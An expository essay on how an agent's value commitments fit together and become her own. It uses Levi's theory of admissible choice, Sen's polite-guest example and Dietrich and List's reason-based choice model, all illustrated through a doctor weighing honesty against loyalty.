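# How an Agent's Values Form a Coherent System, and What It Is to Identify with Them

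## Value commitments, coherence and identification explained

Questions about how a person's values fit together, and what makes them that person's own, span three fields. Ethics concerns which things are worth valuing and how much. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, describes how values bear on the options a person has. The philosophy of agency examines the difference between acting on a motive one endorses and merely being moved by one. Stating the questions clearly requires a few terms from each field.

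### Decision problems and permissible rankings

In a decision problem, an agent, meaning anyone able to deliberate and act, must choose among the available options. Decision theorists usually describe the agent's view of those options as a ranking from better to worse. In *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), Jitendranath gives the standard definition of a best option as one that is at least as good as every other available option. Adding an option can therefore change which one is best. Some decision problems have no best option, for instance because the agent cannot say how the two leading options compare.

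In *Hard Choices* (1986), the American philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "value commitment" for anything an agent accepts that limits how they may rank the options in a decision. Value commitments include moral principles, professional obligations, economic interests, political loyalties, personal ideals and projects, and aesthetic values. For example, an architect's dislike of ornament is a value commitment if it restricts how she ranks two designs.

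In Levi's example, Jones has borrowed money from Smith and can repay her in cash, repay her by cheque, or not repay her. Jones accepts an obligation to pay his debts, so he must rank both cash and cheque above not paying, but he may prefer cash, prefer cheque, or rank the two equally. Counting ties, there are thirteen ways to rank three options, and his commitment rules out all but these three. Each of the three is a permissible ranking, meaning one that the agent's value commitments do not rule out.

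Levi says explicitly that the duty leaves the order of cash and cheque open, which is different from ranking them as equals. Suppose Smith offers to take a penny off the debt if Jones pays by cheque. If cash and cheque had been equal, the penny would put the cheque ahead for anyone who cares about saving a penny. Since their order is open, Jones may still rank cash first, perhaps because he would like to hand the money over in person.

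For this reason Levi thinks it unhelpful to treat a value commitment as a direct instruction about what to do, even though people usually phrase their commitments that way, as in "Pay your debts." In Jones's case, this commitment rules out some rankings and leaves others permissible. A single commitment rarely leaves only one ranking. Cash and cheque are each best on at least one permissible ranking, so both are admissible, and Levi holds that a rational choice need only be admissible.

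An agent also needs facts to rank options by a value commitment. *Uncertainty as a Source of Conflict*, a later chapter of Levi's book, describes a physician who believes that abortion is wrong except to prevent the mother's death or serious physical harm to her. If the physician can tell how the pregnancy will go, the commitment determines which option ranks higher. If not, the physician does not know which option the commitment favours, even though it conflicts with nothing else the physician accepts. A decision can therefore be hard because the agent is missing a fact, even when the agent's values do not clash.

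### Commitments, desires, preferences and goals

A desire is a state people find themselves in, and it can fade without anyone having failed at anything, whereas a value commitment binds the person who holds it. In *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), Levi compared value judgements with religious vows, which often create obligations that only an angel could fulfil. Someone who breaks a promise has still made it, and *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson 2006) similarly compares promises with the commitments that come with belief, while noting that the likeness is imperfect.

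Levi developed the idea of commitment most fully for belief. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, distinguishes three things that people conflate when they say a man believes Bill is Joe's father. The man may be committed to believing it, he may be disposed to behave accordingly, for instance by answering yes if asked, and he may actually have given that answer. Poor memory, limited powers of calculation or emotional disturbance can keep him from living up to the commitment, and he is then obliged to do better. The same distinction applies to values. A doctor can be committed to honesty and generally inclined to it, yet be evasive on a particular occasion.

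People can also have commitments they haven't noticed. In Olsson's example, a woman believes that Nancy is south of Hamburg and learns from a map that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. She is now committed to believing that Nancy is south of Helsinki, even if she hasn't thought of it. But Olsson argues that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes a person at least somewhat more likely to fulfil it. The same applies to values. If a man professed honesty but showed no tendency towards it, most people would doubt that he had the commitment.

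The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y", whereas calling something desired evaluates that thing alone. Jones may prefer the cheque to cash only because his chequebook is nearer, without any value commitment. A value commitment covers a whole class of comparisons, including many the agent has yet to face, and restricts which preferences the agent may form. It need not produce a complete set of preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, a person choosing among five objects knows that she prefers one to all the rest, so she doesn't need to rank the other four.

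A goal is an outcome that an agent tries to bring about, and it is natural to judge actions by how efficiently they serve it. Repaying Smith is a goal, which Jones reaches when he hands over the money, but his commitment to paying debts has no such endpoint. Some value commitments, such as a commitment to a research project, do supply goals. Others would change their character if the agent treated them as goals. A doctor who aimed to maximise honesty in her hospital might lie to one patient to make three colleagues more honest with theirs. A commitment to being honest with her own patients, as most people understand it, rules out that lie.

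Levi thought that value commitments can be revised, although the comparison with vows could suggest that they are fixed for life. *Moral Struggle* (1986), the opening chapter of *Hard Choices*, argues that knowledge of good and evil is as fragmentary as scientific knowledge and just as open to revision. It rejects a picture that Levi draws from the story of Adam, who ate the fruit and from then on knew what was good. On that picture, people may not know the consequences of their actions, but they always know the value of those consequences, and the only moral work left is to strengthen the will.

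### Anna's four commitments and three decisions

Anna is a hospital doctor. She is committed to honesty with her patients, to loyalty to her colleagues, to her research and to her children. She holds all four commitments sincerely, and most weeks she has no trouble acting on them. She now faces three decisions.

A colleague of Anna's has made an error in treating one of her patients, and the patient does not know. Anna can tell the patient or say nothing. Her commitment to honesty ranks telling above silence, while her commitment to loyalty, as she has always understood it, ranks silence higher. If she realizes she could press the colleague to tell the patient himself, her decision problem changes, and she would have to work out where each commitment ranks the new option.

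The same colleague then applies for a post elsewhere and asks Anna for a reference. She can mention the error, write a warm letter that leaves it out, or decline to write. Loyalty favours the warm letter. It is less clear whether her commitment to honesty applies, because it is a commitment to honesty with patients and the letter will go to another hospital. That depends on whether the commitment is only a rule about patients or an instance of a wider one, such as not misleading people who rely on her professional word.

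A conference where she could present her research falls on her daughter's birthday. Her commitment to her research gives her a reason to go, and her commitment to her children gives her a reason to stay home. Honesty and loyalty do not obviously bear on the choice.

Honesty with patients and loyalty to colleagues belong to her profession and to what people ordinarily call morality. Her research and her children are closer to what makes her life worth living from her own point of view. The philosopher Bernard Williams charged traditional ethical theories with sacrificing such personal commitments to duty. *Value Commitments and the Balanced Life* argues that replies to this charge have neglected the basic question of how a person's moral commitments ought to relate to her personal ones. Levi's definition includes both kinds without assuming that either outranks the other.

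### Consistency and coherence

Anna's values are consistent in the usual sense, which is that her commitments do not contradict each other. The philosopher Ruth Marcus gave a precise test for consistency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reports. A set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. Anna could honour all her values in a world where her colleagues make no mistakes and no conference falls on a birthday. *Moral Dilemmas* applies the test to a criminal defence lawyer, who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. Those duties are consistent too, since clients might never lie under oath. But the entry notes that knowing this does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied.

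A contradiction does appear if one adds certain principles about obligation. Suppose a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. If anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and anyone who ought to do something can do it, it follows that the person can do both, which is a contradiction. Some philosophers avoid it by rejecting one of the two principles, and others deny that the person had both obligations. The argument concerns what a person ought to do, so it does not apply directly to value commitments in Levi's sense, which restrict rankings. Such commitments can still clash. If one requires telling the patient to rank above silence and another requires it to rank below, no ranking can satisfy both. Levi's theory of choice under unresolved conflict was made for such cases.

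Coherence is a stronger condition than consistency, because it also requires that some commitments explain or justify others. A commitment to honest dealing and a commitment to collecting stamps are consistent, but neither gives any reason for the other. Anna's honesty with patients and her care over research data may be more closely related. If she holds to both because people's health depends on what doctors report, a single concern explains them. Levi used the word "coherence" in a weaker sense. He held that the coherence rationality requires of beliefs, values and choices is too weak to yield any substantial moral conclusion, and that even so no actual person fully meets it.

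A value system is an agent's value commitments together with the relations of support, priority and conflict among them. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates gives an example of priority when he points out that one should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. The duty to return what one owes is real, but protecting people from harm comes before it. These priorities need not form a fixed ranking of rules. W. D. Ross observed in 1930 that the duty to prevent harm does not always override the duty to keep a promise, because the harm may be slight and the promise important.

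### Identification

When Anna hears about the error, she may feel a brief pleasure at her colleague's embarrassment, but she does not endorse the feeling and would get rid of it if she could. Her honesty, by contrast, seems to be her own. Identification is the relation to a value or motive that makes it the agent's own rather than something that merely occurs in her. Philosophers disagree about what this relation consists in. Some explain it by the agent's attitudes towards her own motives, and others by how a value fits with the rest of what she values.

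An agent can fail to identify with her value commitments as well as with passing feelings. Anna may have picked up her loyalty to colleagues as a junior doctor, on wards where staff didn't report one another. That loyalty restricts how she ranks her options, so it is a value commitment by Levi's definition. But she can still wonder whether it is her own value or a habit of the places where she trained. Similarly, a doctor filling in at a hospital for a month can accept its rules and follow them scrupulously without making them her own.

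Anna's case raises two questions. The first is what makes her four commitments one system rather than four separate concerns, and the second is what makes that system hers. The answers may be connected, if commitments become an agent's own by fitting together, but they may also be independent. Anna could follow a professional code whose parts all support one another and still feel alienated from it, or she could identify fully with her commitments to both her research and her children without having found anything that unites them.

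## How several value commitments bear on one decision

Anna's commitment to honesty favors telling the patient, while her commitment to loyalty favors saying nothing. Strictly speaking, her commitments therefore leave her with no permissible ranking and no admissible option. Levi's account of rational choice in *Hard Choices* covers people in her position, but only if they first loosen their commitments.

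### From commitments to admissible options

Levi uses the term "value structure" for the set of rankings that an agent's commitments permit. In *Choice and Foreknowledge* (1986), the fourth chapter of the book, he calls an option "V-admissible" if it is best according to at least one of these rankings. If the set contains only one ranking, the agent chooses the best option. If it contains several, the agent is in conflict and may choose any admissible option.

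Conflict in this sense can be trivial. Jones is in conflict over whether to repay Smith in cash or by cheque because he may rank either first. He can do whichever he likes. Anna's conflict is more serious. She has to weaken her position before she can use Levi's rule, and Levi models this step on what two people do when they disagree.

Suppose one person is certain that a letter went out on Monday and another is certain that it went out on Tuesday. Neither can argue from their own certainty without begging the question, but they can retreat to their shared belief that the letter went out on one of those two days and investigate from there. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, extends the idea to evaluations. People who rank options differently can retreat to a position that treats both rankings as permissible and keeps everything the two agree on.

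Anna can decide on her own to stop treating either ranking as required. Telling the patient about the error and staying silent then both become admissible. She can still rule out announcing the error to the whole ward, as long as both commitments rank that below telling the patient in private.

### Mixtures and compromises

Anna's third option is to press her colleague to tell the patient himself. Levi's 2006 paper has an example with the same structure, in which George and Tony must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and "cutting and running" last, and Tony's ranking is the reverse. If theirs were the only permissible rankings, they could never choose the phased withdrawal, because neither puts it first. Levi thinks the admissibility of a compromise should depend on how good a compromise it is.

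Rankings alone do not show how good a compromise is, so Levi uses numerical scores, which decision theorists call utilities. Say that honesty gives telling the patient 10, pressing the colleague 6 and silence 0, while loyalty gives them 0, 6 and 10. A mixture of the two is a weighted average. If honesty has weight *w*, loyalty has weight 1 − *w*, and an option's mixed score is

*w* × (honesty score) + (1 − *w*) × (loyalty score).

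Telling then scores 10*w*, silence scores 10(1 − *w*), and pressing the colleague scores 6 whatever the weight.

| Weight on honesty | Tell the patient | Press the colleague | Stay silent | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | Stay silent |
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | Stay silent |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Press the colleague |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | 3 | Tell the patient |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Tell the patient |

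Pressing the colleague is best when the weight on honesty is between 0.4 and 0.6. Levi counts every weighted average of two permissible evaluations as permissible, so all three options are admissible.

Now suppose the colleague has left the hospital, and the only middle course is to drop the patient a vague hint, which scores 4 by both commitments. Either telling or silence scores at least 5 under any weighting, so no weighting ranks the hint first. The hint is therefore inadmissible, even though, like pressing the colleague, it ranks second by both commitments. Levi calls such an option "second worst" because it is closer to the bottom than the top by both commitments.

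When a compromise has two different scores, and the other two options are scored as they are here, some weighting ranks the compromise first if its scores add up to at least 10, and none does if they add up to less. Levi states the rule slightly too broadly when he says that a middle option is admissible whenever it reaches the halfway mark on at least one evaluation. An option that scored 7 for honesty and 2 for loyalty would pass that test, but no weighting ranks it first.

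Anna can apply this test without a common unit for honesty and loyalty. The figures 0.4 and 0.6 depend on scoring both values from 0 to 10. If loyalty were scored from 0 to 100 instead, pressing the colleague would be best for weights on honesty between about 0.87 and 0.94. The option would still be admissible because some weights would still make it best.

Levi's main argument for allowing mixtures is that they preserve every judgement the conflicting evaluations share, including comparisons of gambles. Under both of Anna's commitments, a coin toss between telling and silence is worth 5, pressing the colleague is better than the toss, and dropping a hint is worse. Any evaluation that preserves all such shared judgements is a weighted average of the two conflicting ones, and Levi thinks that someone who has suspended judgement between them has no grounds for excluding any of these averages.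 He regards this as a requirement to keep an open mind.

People who think that some values should never be traded will object. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites Kantian moral theories, which hold that things can have a price but rational agents have dignity, and that it is wrong to treat a person as having a price. Someone who thinks a patient's right to the truth should never be traded could express this in Levi's terms by treating only the ranking of options by honesty as permissible. Levi's account fits less well with someone who thinks neither of two conflicting values should ever be traded, because once they treat both values' rankings as permissible, Levi requires them to treat every trade-off between the two as permissible too.

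### Which options are available

Suppose the hospital now requires some form of disclosure, so Anna must either tell the patient plainly or drop the hint. The hint scores 4 and telling scores 10*w*, so the hint is best whenever *w*, the weight on honesty, is below 0.4. The hint has therefore become admissible, though it was inadmissible when she could also stay silent. The same happens if she can only hint or stay silent.

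Many economists regard this as inconsistent. On the usual view, an option that is acceptable against each alternative separately should be acceptable against all of them together. Stewart (2015), in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, uses bets on an urn whose contents are partly unknown to show how Levi's rule violates this condition. The rule does meet another standard condition, that removing other options from a menu never makes an admissible option inadmissible.

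A more permissive rule, called maximality, avoids this result. It excludes an option only if a single other option beats it on every permissible ranking. The rule would allow the hint, since neither telling nor silence beats it on every such ranking. The economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley favoured maximality, but Levi rejects it as too lax. Anna's case supports him, because both her commitments rank tossing a coin between telling and silence above the hint. A defender of maximality could answer that Anna would not consider tossing a coin over a patient's treatment, so the comparison shouldn't count against the hint.

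### Choosing among admissible options

Several options are often admissible, and Levi allows further criteria to choose among them. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, illustrates this with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn holds 1 red ball, 89 white and 10 blue, and the prizes depend on the colour of a ball drawn at random. A man Levi calls Mr. Unsurething faces two separate choices.

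| Choice | Option | Red (1 ball) | White (89 balls) | Blue (10 balls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| I | B | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
| II | C | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| II | D | $0 | $0 | $5 million |

Allais reported that prudent people most often choose A over B and D over C. This appears to violate the statistician L. J. Savage's "sure-thing principle", according to which an outcome that is the same for both options should not affect the choice between them. In each choice, a white ball pays the same whichever option is chosen. Without the white balls the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

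In terms of expected utility, both choices depend on whether the step from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times as much as the step from $1 million to $5 million. Levi suggests that Unsurething may have no settled answer. If so, both options are admissible in each choice, and he can decide by security, which means comparing the worst that could happen under each option. A pays at least $1 million and B might pay nothing, so he takes A. C and D might both pay nothing, so he compares their next-worst results and takes D. Since he does not prefer A to B or D to C all things considered, he has not violated Savage's principle.

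Anna could use a similar rule, judging each option by the lower of its scores for honesty and loyalty and choosing the option where that score is highest. Telling and silence would both get 0 and pressing the colleague would get 6, so she would press the colleague. In the version with the hint, she would choose the hint, which gets 4. But Levi applies secondary criteria only to options that are already admissible, and the hint is not. The rule also compares honesty scores directly with loyalty scores, so unlike admissibility, its result depends on the scales she uses.

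### Conflict as a kind of doubt

Levi's treatment of conflict comes from the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. As Olsson explains, Peirce held that people need not justify their settled beliefs to themselves. Inquiry starts when something, usually a surprise, puts a belief in real doubt, and its aim is to settle the matter again. Likewise, Anna did not need to justify her loyalty while it gave her no trouble, but the error gives her a reason to suspend judgement and inquire.

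*Learning the Value of Value Learning* reports Levi's advice that an agent in such a conflict should first identify the values relevant to it. Anna might ask whether loyalty to a colleague ever required her to hide his mistakes. She might also find out whether the error affects the patient's future treatment, or look for options she has missed.

The comparison with doubt has a limit, because Levi denies that value judgements are true or false. His argument, which Olsson sets out for probabilities, begins with someone who is unsure whether the objective probability of an event is 0.4 or 0.6. If they think the two equally likely, their own degree of belief in the event is 0.5. That is a definite third opinion, so they are not in suspense between the original two. Levi concludes that such probability judgements are neither true nor false, and he extends the conclusion to value judgements. If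 Anna thought the scores based on honesty and those based on loyalty were equally likely to be the true ones, and averaged them, she would have a definite ranking with pressing the colleague on top, and would have settled the conflict without any inquiry.

This is also why the account includes mixtures. The letter went out on Monday or Tuesday, and suspending judgement does not add a third possible day. But if evaluations are not true or false, Anna is not limited in this way to the two evaluations she started with. Someone who believes in facts about value could reply that a person can be unsure of those facts without assigning probabilities to them, in which case the argument's starting assumption would be false.

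Anna may have to act before she finishes her inquiry. Levi thinks she can then choose any admissible option with the conflict still unresolved. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young man is torn between devotion to his mother and joining the Free French. Sartre thinks the young man's decision resolves the conflict. Levi disagrees, and says the young man could join without regarding this as best, all things considered. Similarly, if Anna tells her patient on Friday because the patient is going home, it does not follow that she now values honesty more than loyalty. She can keep thinking about it, and might choose differently next time.

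The last chapter of *Hard Choices* quotes the pragmatist John Dewey on wanting such questions settled beforehand: "Love of certainty is a demand for guarantees in advance of action." Levi was equally critical of the idea that having to act excuses jumping to a conclusion. Anna's deadline obliges her to do something about the patient, but it gives her no new reason to rank one commitment above the other.

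### Conflicting values and uncertain facts

The scores so far are for a case in which Anna knows what each option will lead to. If she doesn't, she also needs probabilities, and she may be undecided about those too. Under Levi's cross product rule, she must combine every permissible probability judgement with every permissible evaluation of the consequences, so two of each would give her four ways to evaluate her options.

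Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish challenged the cross product rule in 1989. Their objection is easiest to see with two doctors who both think Anna should tell the patient. One expects a formal complaint and would welcome it, because it would improve the ward. The other dreads a complaint but thinks it unlikely. The rule also admits the combination of expecting a complaint and dreading it, which could favour silence, so it can overturn a preference that both doctors share. Yet Levi had defended the rule in 1986 on the ground that unanimous preferences should be preserved. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that when two people differ in both their probabilities and their values, no real compromise between their overall evaluations preserves everything they agree on.

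Levi accepts the proof but not the objection. He thinks the doctors should look for common ground on the facts and on the values separately, which gives four points of view to consider. On his view, probabilities should depend on the evidence, so a conflict over values should not affect them. His critics instead treat evaluations of whole options as basic and derive probabilities and values from those. Levi admits that it is hard to settle this disagreement without begging the question. His position seems reasonable in the case of the two doctors, since each thinks the other reached the right answer through two mistakes.

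Leeds (1990), in *Levi's Decision Theory*, also denied that an agent is committed to every evaluation the rule can construct. He argued that Levi's criterion gives different results depending on how finely the agent divides up the possible consequences. Suppose one adviser tells Anna that the patient will probably complain and that the hospital would probably uphold the complaint, while another thinks both unlikely. If she lists "a complaint" as a single consequence, its value depends on the chance that the hospital upholds it. The rule would then let her combine one adviser's estimate of that chance with the other's estimate of whether the patient will complain, even though neither adviser holds both views. If she lists "complaint upheld" and "complaint dismissed" separately, the rule no longer allows this combination.

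In *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, Levi (1999) answered both objections. He argued that he and his critics disagree about how far belief, probability and value can be separated. Levi wants an agent to be able to revise value commitments without revising probability judgements, and vice versa. His reply works best if Anna describes the consequences in enough detail that their value to her does not depend on what she thinks likely. That may be difficult in practice, because most descriptions of what might happen leave some details unspecified.

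Neither objection affects the original example, in which Anna knows what her options lead to and is undecided only about values. But uncertainty creates a problem for any theory that allows such conflict. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody lists several plausible constraints on choosing under uncertainty when values may be incommensurable, and argues that no decision theory can satisfy them all.

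### One overall ranking, or options on a par

Most decision theorists hold that a rational agent always has one overall ranking of the options. Savage's version of expected utility theory requires a single set of probabilities and a single set of utilities, which together determine that ranking. Moral philosophers often assume something similar. Levi observes that they typically look for a higher principle to decide between two moral principles that conflict. On this view, either Anna must settle how much honesty and loyalty matter before she chooses, or her choice shows how she has settled it.

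A single ranking gives far more guidance than Levi's theory, which permits all three of Anna's options. If she puts the weight on honesty at 0.55, she should press the colleague. But it is hard to say what would justify 0.55 over, say, 0.65, at which she should tell the patient. Levi makes the same point about Unsurething. He thinks it would be absurd to assume that a rational person always has further commitments that settle the question, and equally absurd to demand that he settle it without a reason. Defenders of a single ranking can answer that people routinely make comparisons they cannot fully justify, without being irrational.

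Levi also draws support from group decisions. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining citizens' rankings into one social ranking can meet a short list of seemingly reasonable conditions. Levi argues that the contradiction comes from insisting that society resolve every conflict among its citizens, and that a society, like a person, can sometimes choose rationally without doing so. He concedes that this does not fully solve the problem, because Arrow's conditions would prevent society from ever resolving such conflicts, though it sometimes should.

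The philosopher Ruth Chang offers another alternative to the single ranking. She argues that two comparable options can be on a par, a relation distinct from the usual three of better, worse and equally good. Suppose that a career in law and a career in music seem to a graduate neither better nor worse than each other. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law better, but often it doesn't. Similarly, a penny off Jones's debt need not make him prefer the cheque. Chang concludes that the two careers are comparable but not equal, so choosing between them is still a matter for practical reason.

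Chang's claim is about how the options compare, while Levi's is about what an agent's commitments permit. The graduate might learn everything relevant and still find the careers on a par, and for Chang this would not mean that the graduate had left anything unsettled. Chang argues that the graduate can then put her will behind one of the careers and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Levi sees an unresolved conflict as more like an open question, which further inquiry might bear on even after the agent has acted.

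One way to model parity uses permissible preferences, much as Levi does, and counts two options as on a par if it is rational to prefer either one. But parity is a relation between two options, while Levi's rule applies to the whole menu. On this model, Anna's vague hint would be on a par with telling the patient and also with staying silent. If she may choose any option that is not worse than any other, she may give the hint. Levi's rule would forbid the hint as long as telling the patient and staying silent are both available.

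## How one set of values can account for many decisions

Suppose Anna tells her patient about the error and, a month later, leaves it out of a warm reference for her colleague. She may have acted on the same values both times, or her values may have changed in between. To tell which, we need to know what must stay the same from one decision to the next for her values to count as unchanged.

An obvious candidate is her ranking of the options. Economists traditionally explain a person's choices by a single ranking, from which she always picks the highest available option. A fixed ranking implies the condition mentioned earlier, that removing other options never makes an acceptable option unacceptable, so it can't explain choices that violate this condition. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a man who chooses apple pie over brownies, but chooses the brownies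 when he hears that there is also chocolate mousse. No strict ranking of desserts fits both choices, and an onlooker might doubt that he is rational.

### The polite guest

A sensible person can make choices that no single ranking of the options fits. In an example from Amartya Sen, a host offers a guest a small, a medium and a large slice of cake. The guest would like more cake but thinks it greedy to take the largest slice, so she takes the medium one. When the host offers only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one for the same reason. To fit both choices, a ranking would have to put medium above small and also small above medium.

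Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking beyond them to the person's objectives, values or norms. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, argued that the idea is bizarre. The guest's choices, for example, make sense once we know her aim. The man's choices of dessert might also make sense if, for instance, he took the mousse as a sign that the kitchen had a good pastry cook.

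A defender of fixed rankings can reply that the example describes the options in too little detail. Taking the medium slice when it is the largest is a different act from taking it when a larger one remains, and a ranking of acts described this way fits both choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly argues that politeness isn't an intrinsic property of a biscuit, so a realistic model of what people care about must describe the alternatives in more detail.

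### Properties and their weights

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who work in economics and philosophy, developed a model that accounts for the guest's choices without splitting the medium slice into two options. Their *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013) proposes that people's preferences depend on which reasons move them and how they weigh those reasons. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) extends the model to choices that vary with the context, and *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017) uses it to represent moral theories.

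The model starts from the properties that options have in a context, which is the situation in which the choice is made, including the other options available. A slice's size depends only on the slice, while whether the plate includes chocolate cake depends only on the context. Being the largest slice on offer depends on both, so the medium slice can have that property on one plate and lack it on another.

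A relevance function picks out which properties matter in each context, and a weighing relation compares bundles of these properties. Let *N*(*x*, *K*) be the relevant properties that option *x* has in context *K*. Then *x* is permissible when *N*(*x*, *K*) weighs at least as much as *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*.

For the guest, the relevant properties are a slice's size and whether it is the largest on offer.

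| Slices on the plate | Small slice | Medium slice | Large slice | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium, large | small | medium | large, largest on offer | Medium |
| Small, medium | small | medium, largest on offer | (not available) | Small |

Her weighing relation ranks every bundle that includes "largest on offer" below every bundle that doesn't, and otherwise ranks bigger slices above smaller ones. On the first plate, "medium" outweighs both other bundles. On the second, "small" outweighs "medium, largest on offer". Her ranking of the small and medium slices has reversed, but the same properties matter to her and she weighs them the same way.

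The relation compares whole bundles of properties because how a property counts can depend on the other properties in the bundle. Dietrich and List quote the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who points out that the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it when the act protests a law that intrudes on private life. In a simpler special case, each property has a fixed weight, and a bundle's weight is the sum of its properties' weights.

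### What stays fixed when preferences change

What matters to a person can also change from one occasion to the next. In an example from Dietrich and List, a person gives a weight of 2 to health care covering everyone and a weight of 1 to its being cheap for her. When both matter to her, she prefers an expensive system that covers everyone to a cheap one that leaves people out, by 2 to 1. When only her own costs matter to her, she prefers the cheap system, by 1 to 0, even though the weights are the same.

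Dietrich and List proved that one weighing relation can represent all of a person's preferences, even as the properties that matter to her change, if and only if the preferences meet two conditions. She must be indifferent between options that have the same relevant properties. And when a further property comes to matter, her preference between two options that both lack it must not change. For example, someone who begins to care whether dinner includes Bordeaux should not change her preference between two dinners without wine.

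In the 2016 version, the relevance function must also follow a rule that what matters to an agent can differ between two contexts only if some property of the contexts differs. Dietrich and List illustrate this with Weak-willed William, who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind until he smells chocolate, and then takes the biggest fruit he can. They suggest that shifts like his often reflect limited rationality, while a steady concern with how an option relates to its context, like the guest's concern with politeness, is often a sophisticated form of rationality.

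Strictly speaking, William also acts on one system, because his weighing relation and the rule for when politeness matters both stay fixed. But most people would say he has polite values and sometimes fails to live up to them. The model represents a lapse and a value in the same way, so it needs something like Levi's distinction between having a commitment and fulfilling it.

A weighing relation can also be circular even if it stays fixed. In another example from Dietrich and List, there are three cars, each with exactly two of the properties fast, big and environmentally friendly. A buyer who attends to two properties at a time might weigh speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. He can still rank the three cars consistently as long as the same properties matter to him throughout. His preferences could become circular if different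 properties mattered to him when he compared different pairs of cars, or if he cared about all three properties and could also buy cars with just one of them. Dietrich and List proved that if there is an option for every possible combination of properties, an agent who meets their two conditions has a weighing relation without such circles.

### When any pattern of choices would fit

Allowing "largest on offer" as a property lets a system account for the polite guest's choices, but each added property also makes it easier to fit a system to anyone. Suppose a guest takes one slice from every plate that holds at least two of the three sizes. There are four such plates, and 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways of choosing from them. A strict ranking of slices can produce only 6 of these patterns. Systems that use size and "largest on offer" can produce 10, including the polite guest's. They can't produce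 the pattern of a guest who takes the large slice when only one other size is offered, but the medium slice when all three are.

With enough properties, some system will produce any of the 24 possible patterns of choice. Dietrich and List show this by allowing properties as specific as "being the medium slice on the plate with all three". Each such property belongs to one option in one context, so the weighing relation can rank whatever the person took above whatever they left. A system built this way explains no more than answering "I preferred it" when someone asks why you became a teacher and not a banker. A fixed ranking can also fit any pattern if its defenders may redescribe the options freely, because no two choices can conflict once the medium slice on each plate counts as a separate option.

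Dietrich and List think one must commit, at least provisionally, to a limited set of properties that might matter to someone. A shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low in fat, but it is far-fetched to suppose she cares whether its label has an even number of letters. They compare this commitment to the background assumptions scientists need to test a theory. When Mercury's orbit didn't match Newton's theory, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was responsible. Adding a property can likewise save a claim about someone's values from contrary evidence, but the property needs independent support, just as Vulcan did. The property of being the largest slice on offer has that support, since many people learn as children not to take the largest slice.

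Requiring a stable weighing relation has force only when the stock of properties is limited. Dietrich and List imagine two parents, Alf and Bert, who should each give their own child's welfare twice the weight of the other child's. If the relevant properties are Alfie's welfare and Bertie's welfare, the two parents weigh them differently. If the properties are "my child's welfare" and "the other child's welfare", a single weighing relation serves both parents. Changing the properties in this way can turn many systems with varying weights into systems with fixed weights. For example, if Anna seems to give honesty less weight at night, someone could always add "it is night" to the properties that matter to her.

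New decisions are a further test. A ranking of the three slices doesn't cover a fourth, but a weighing relation over properties can imply how the guest will choose when one is added. Suppose the polite guest's liking for bigger slices extends to larger sizes. When the host adds an extra-large slice, she will then take the large one she has refused until now.

Dietrich and List distinguish more and less cautious versions of such predictions. The most cautious cover only contexts whose options have exactly the same combinations of properties as the options in some context already observed. The boldest leave out properties that have not mattered so far, and rest on the assumption that no new feature of the context will change what matters. Such predictions are more reliable if the observed decisions were varied. Someone who has never watched a shopper choose among luxury goods can't know whether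 luxury changes what the shopper cares about. A system of values that fits past choices only by coincidence is more likely to give wrong predictions in new contexts.

### Different systems behind the same choices

Even if we consider only a short list of plausible properties, several systems may fit the same choices. The polite guest might avoid any slice of the largest size, or only a slice bigger than all the others. Both systems fit her two choices, but they differ if the plate holds two large slices and a small one. Under the first, she would take the small slice. Under the second, she could take a large one.

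Other pairs of systems agree in every context under consideration. Dietrich and List describe Chocoholic Coco, who picks a fruit at random unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, in which case he takes the largest. Perhaps the smell of chocolate makes him care about size. Or perhaps the same properties always matter to him, including the presence of chocolate, and his weighing relation treats all sizes as equal when there is no chocolate. Dietrich and List proved that any system in which the relevant properties change with the context can be replaced by one in which they stay the same, without changing the resulting choices. The two systems may still lead to different predictions when extended to new contexts.

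The 2013 paper's result that a person's weighing relation is essentially unique doesn't rule this out, because it takes as given which reasons move the person on each occasion, and choices alone don't reveal those reasons. Dietrich and List suggest using other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons, and add that people may know which properties they care about better than they know what made them care. They also suggest preferring systems in which few properties matter and the list of those properties changes little from one context to the next. These aims can conflict, since Coco's list is the same in every context only if it is longer than he needs when there is no chocolate.

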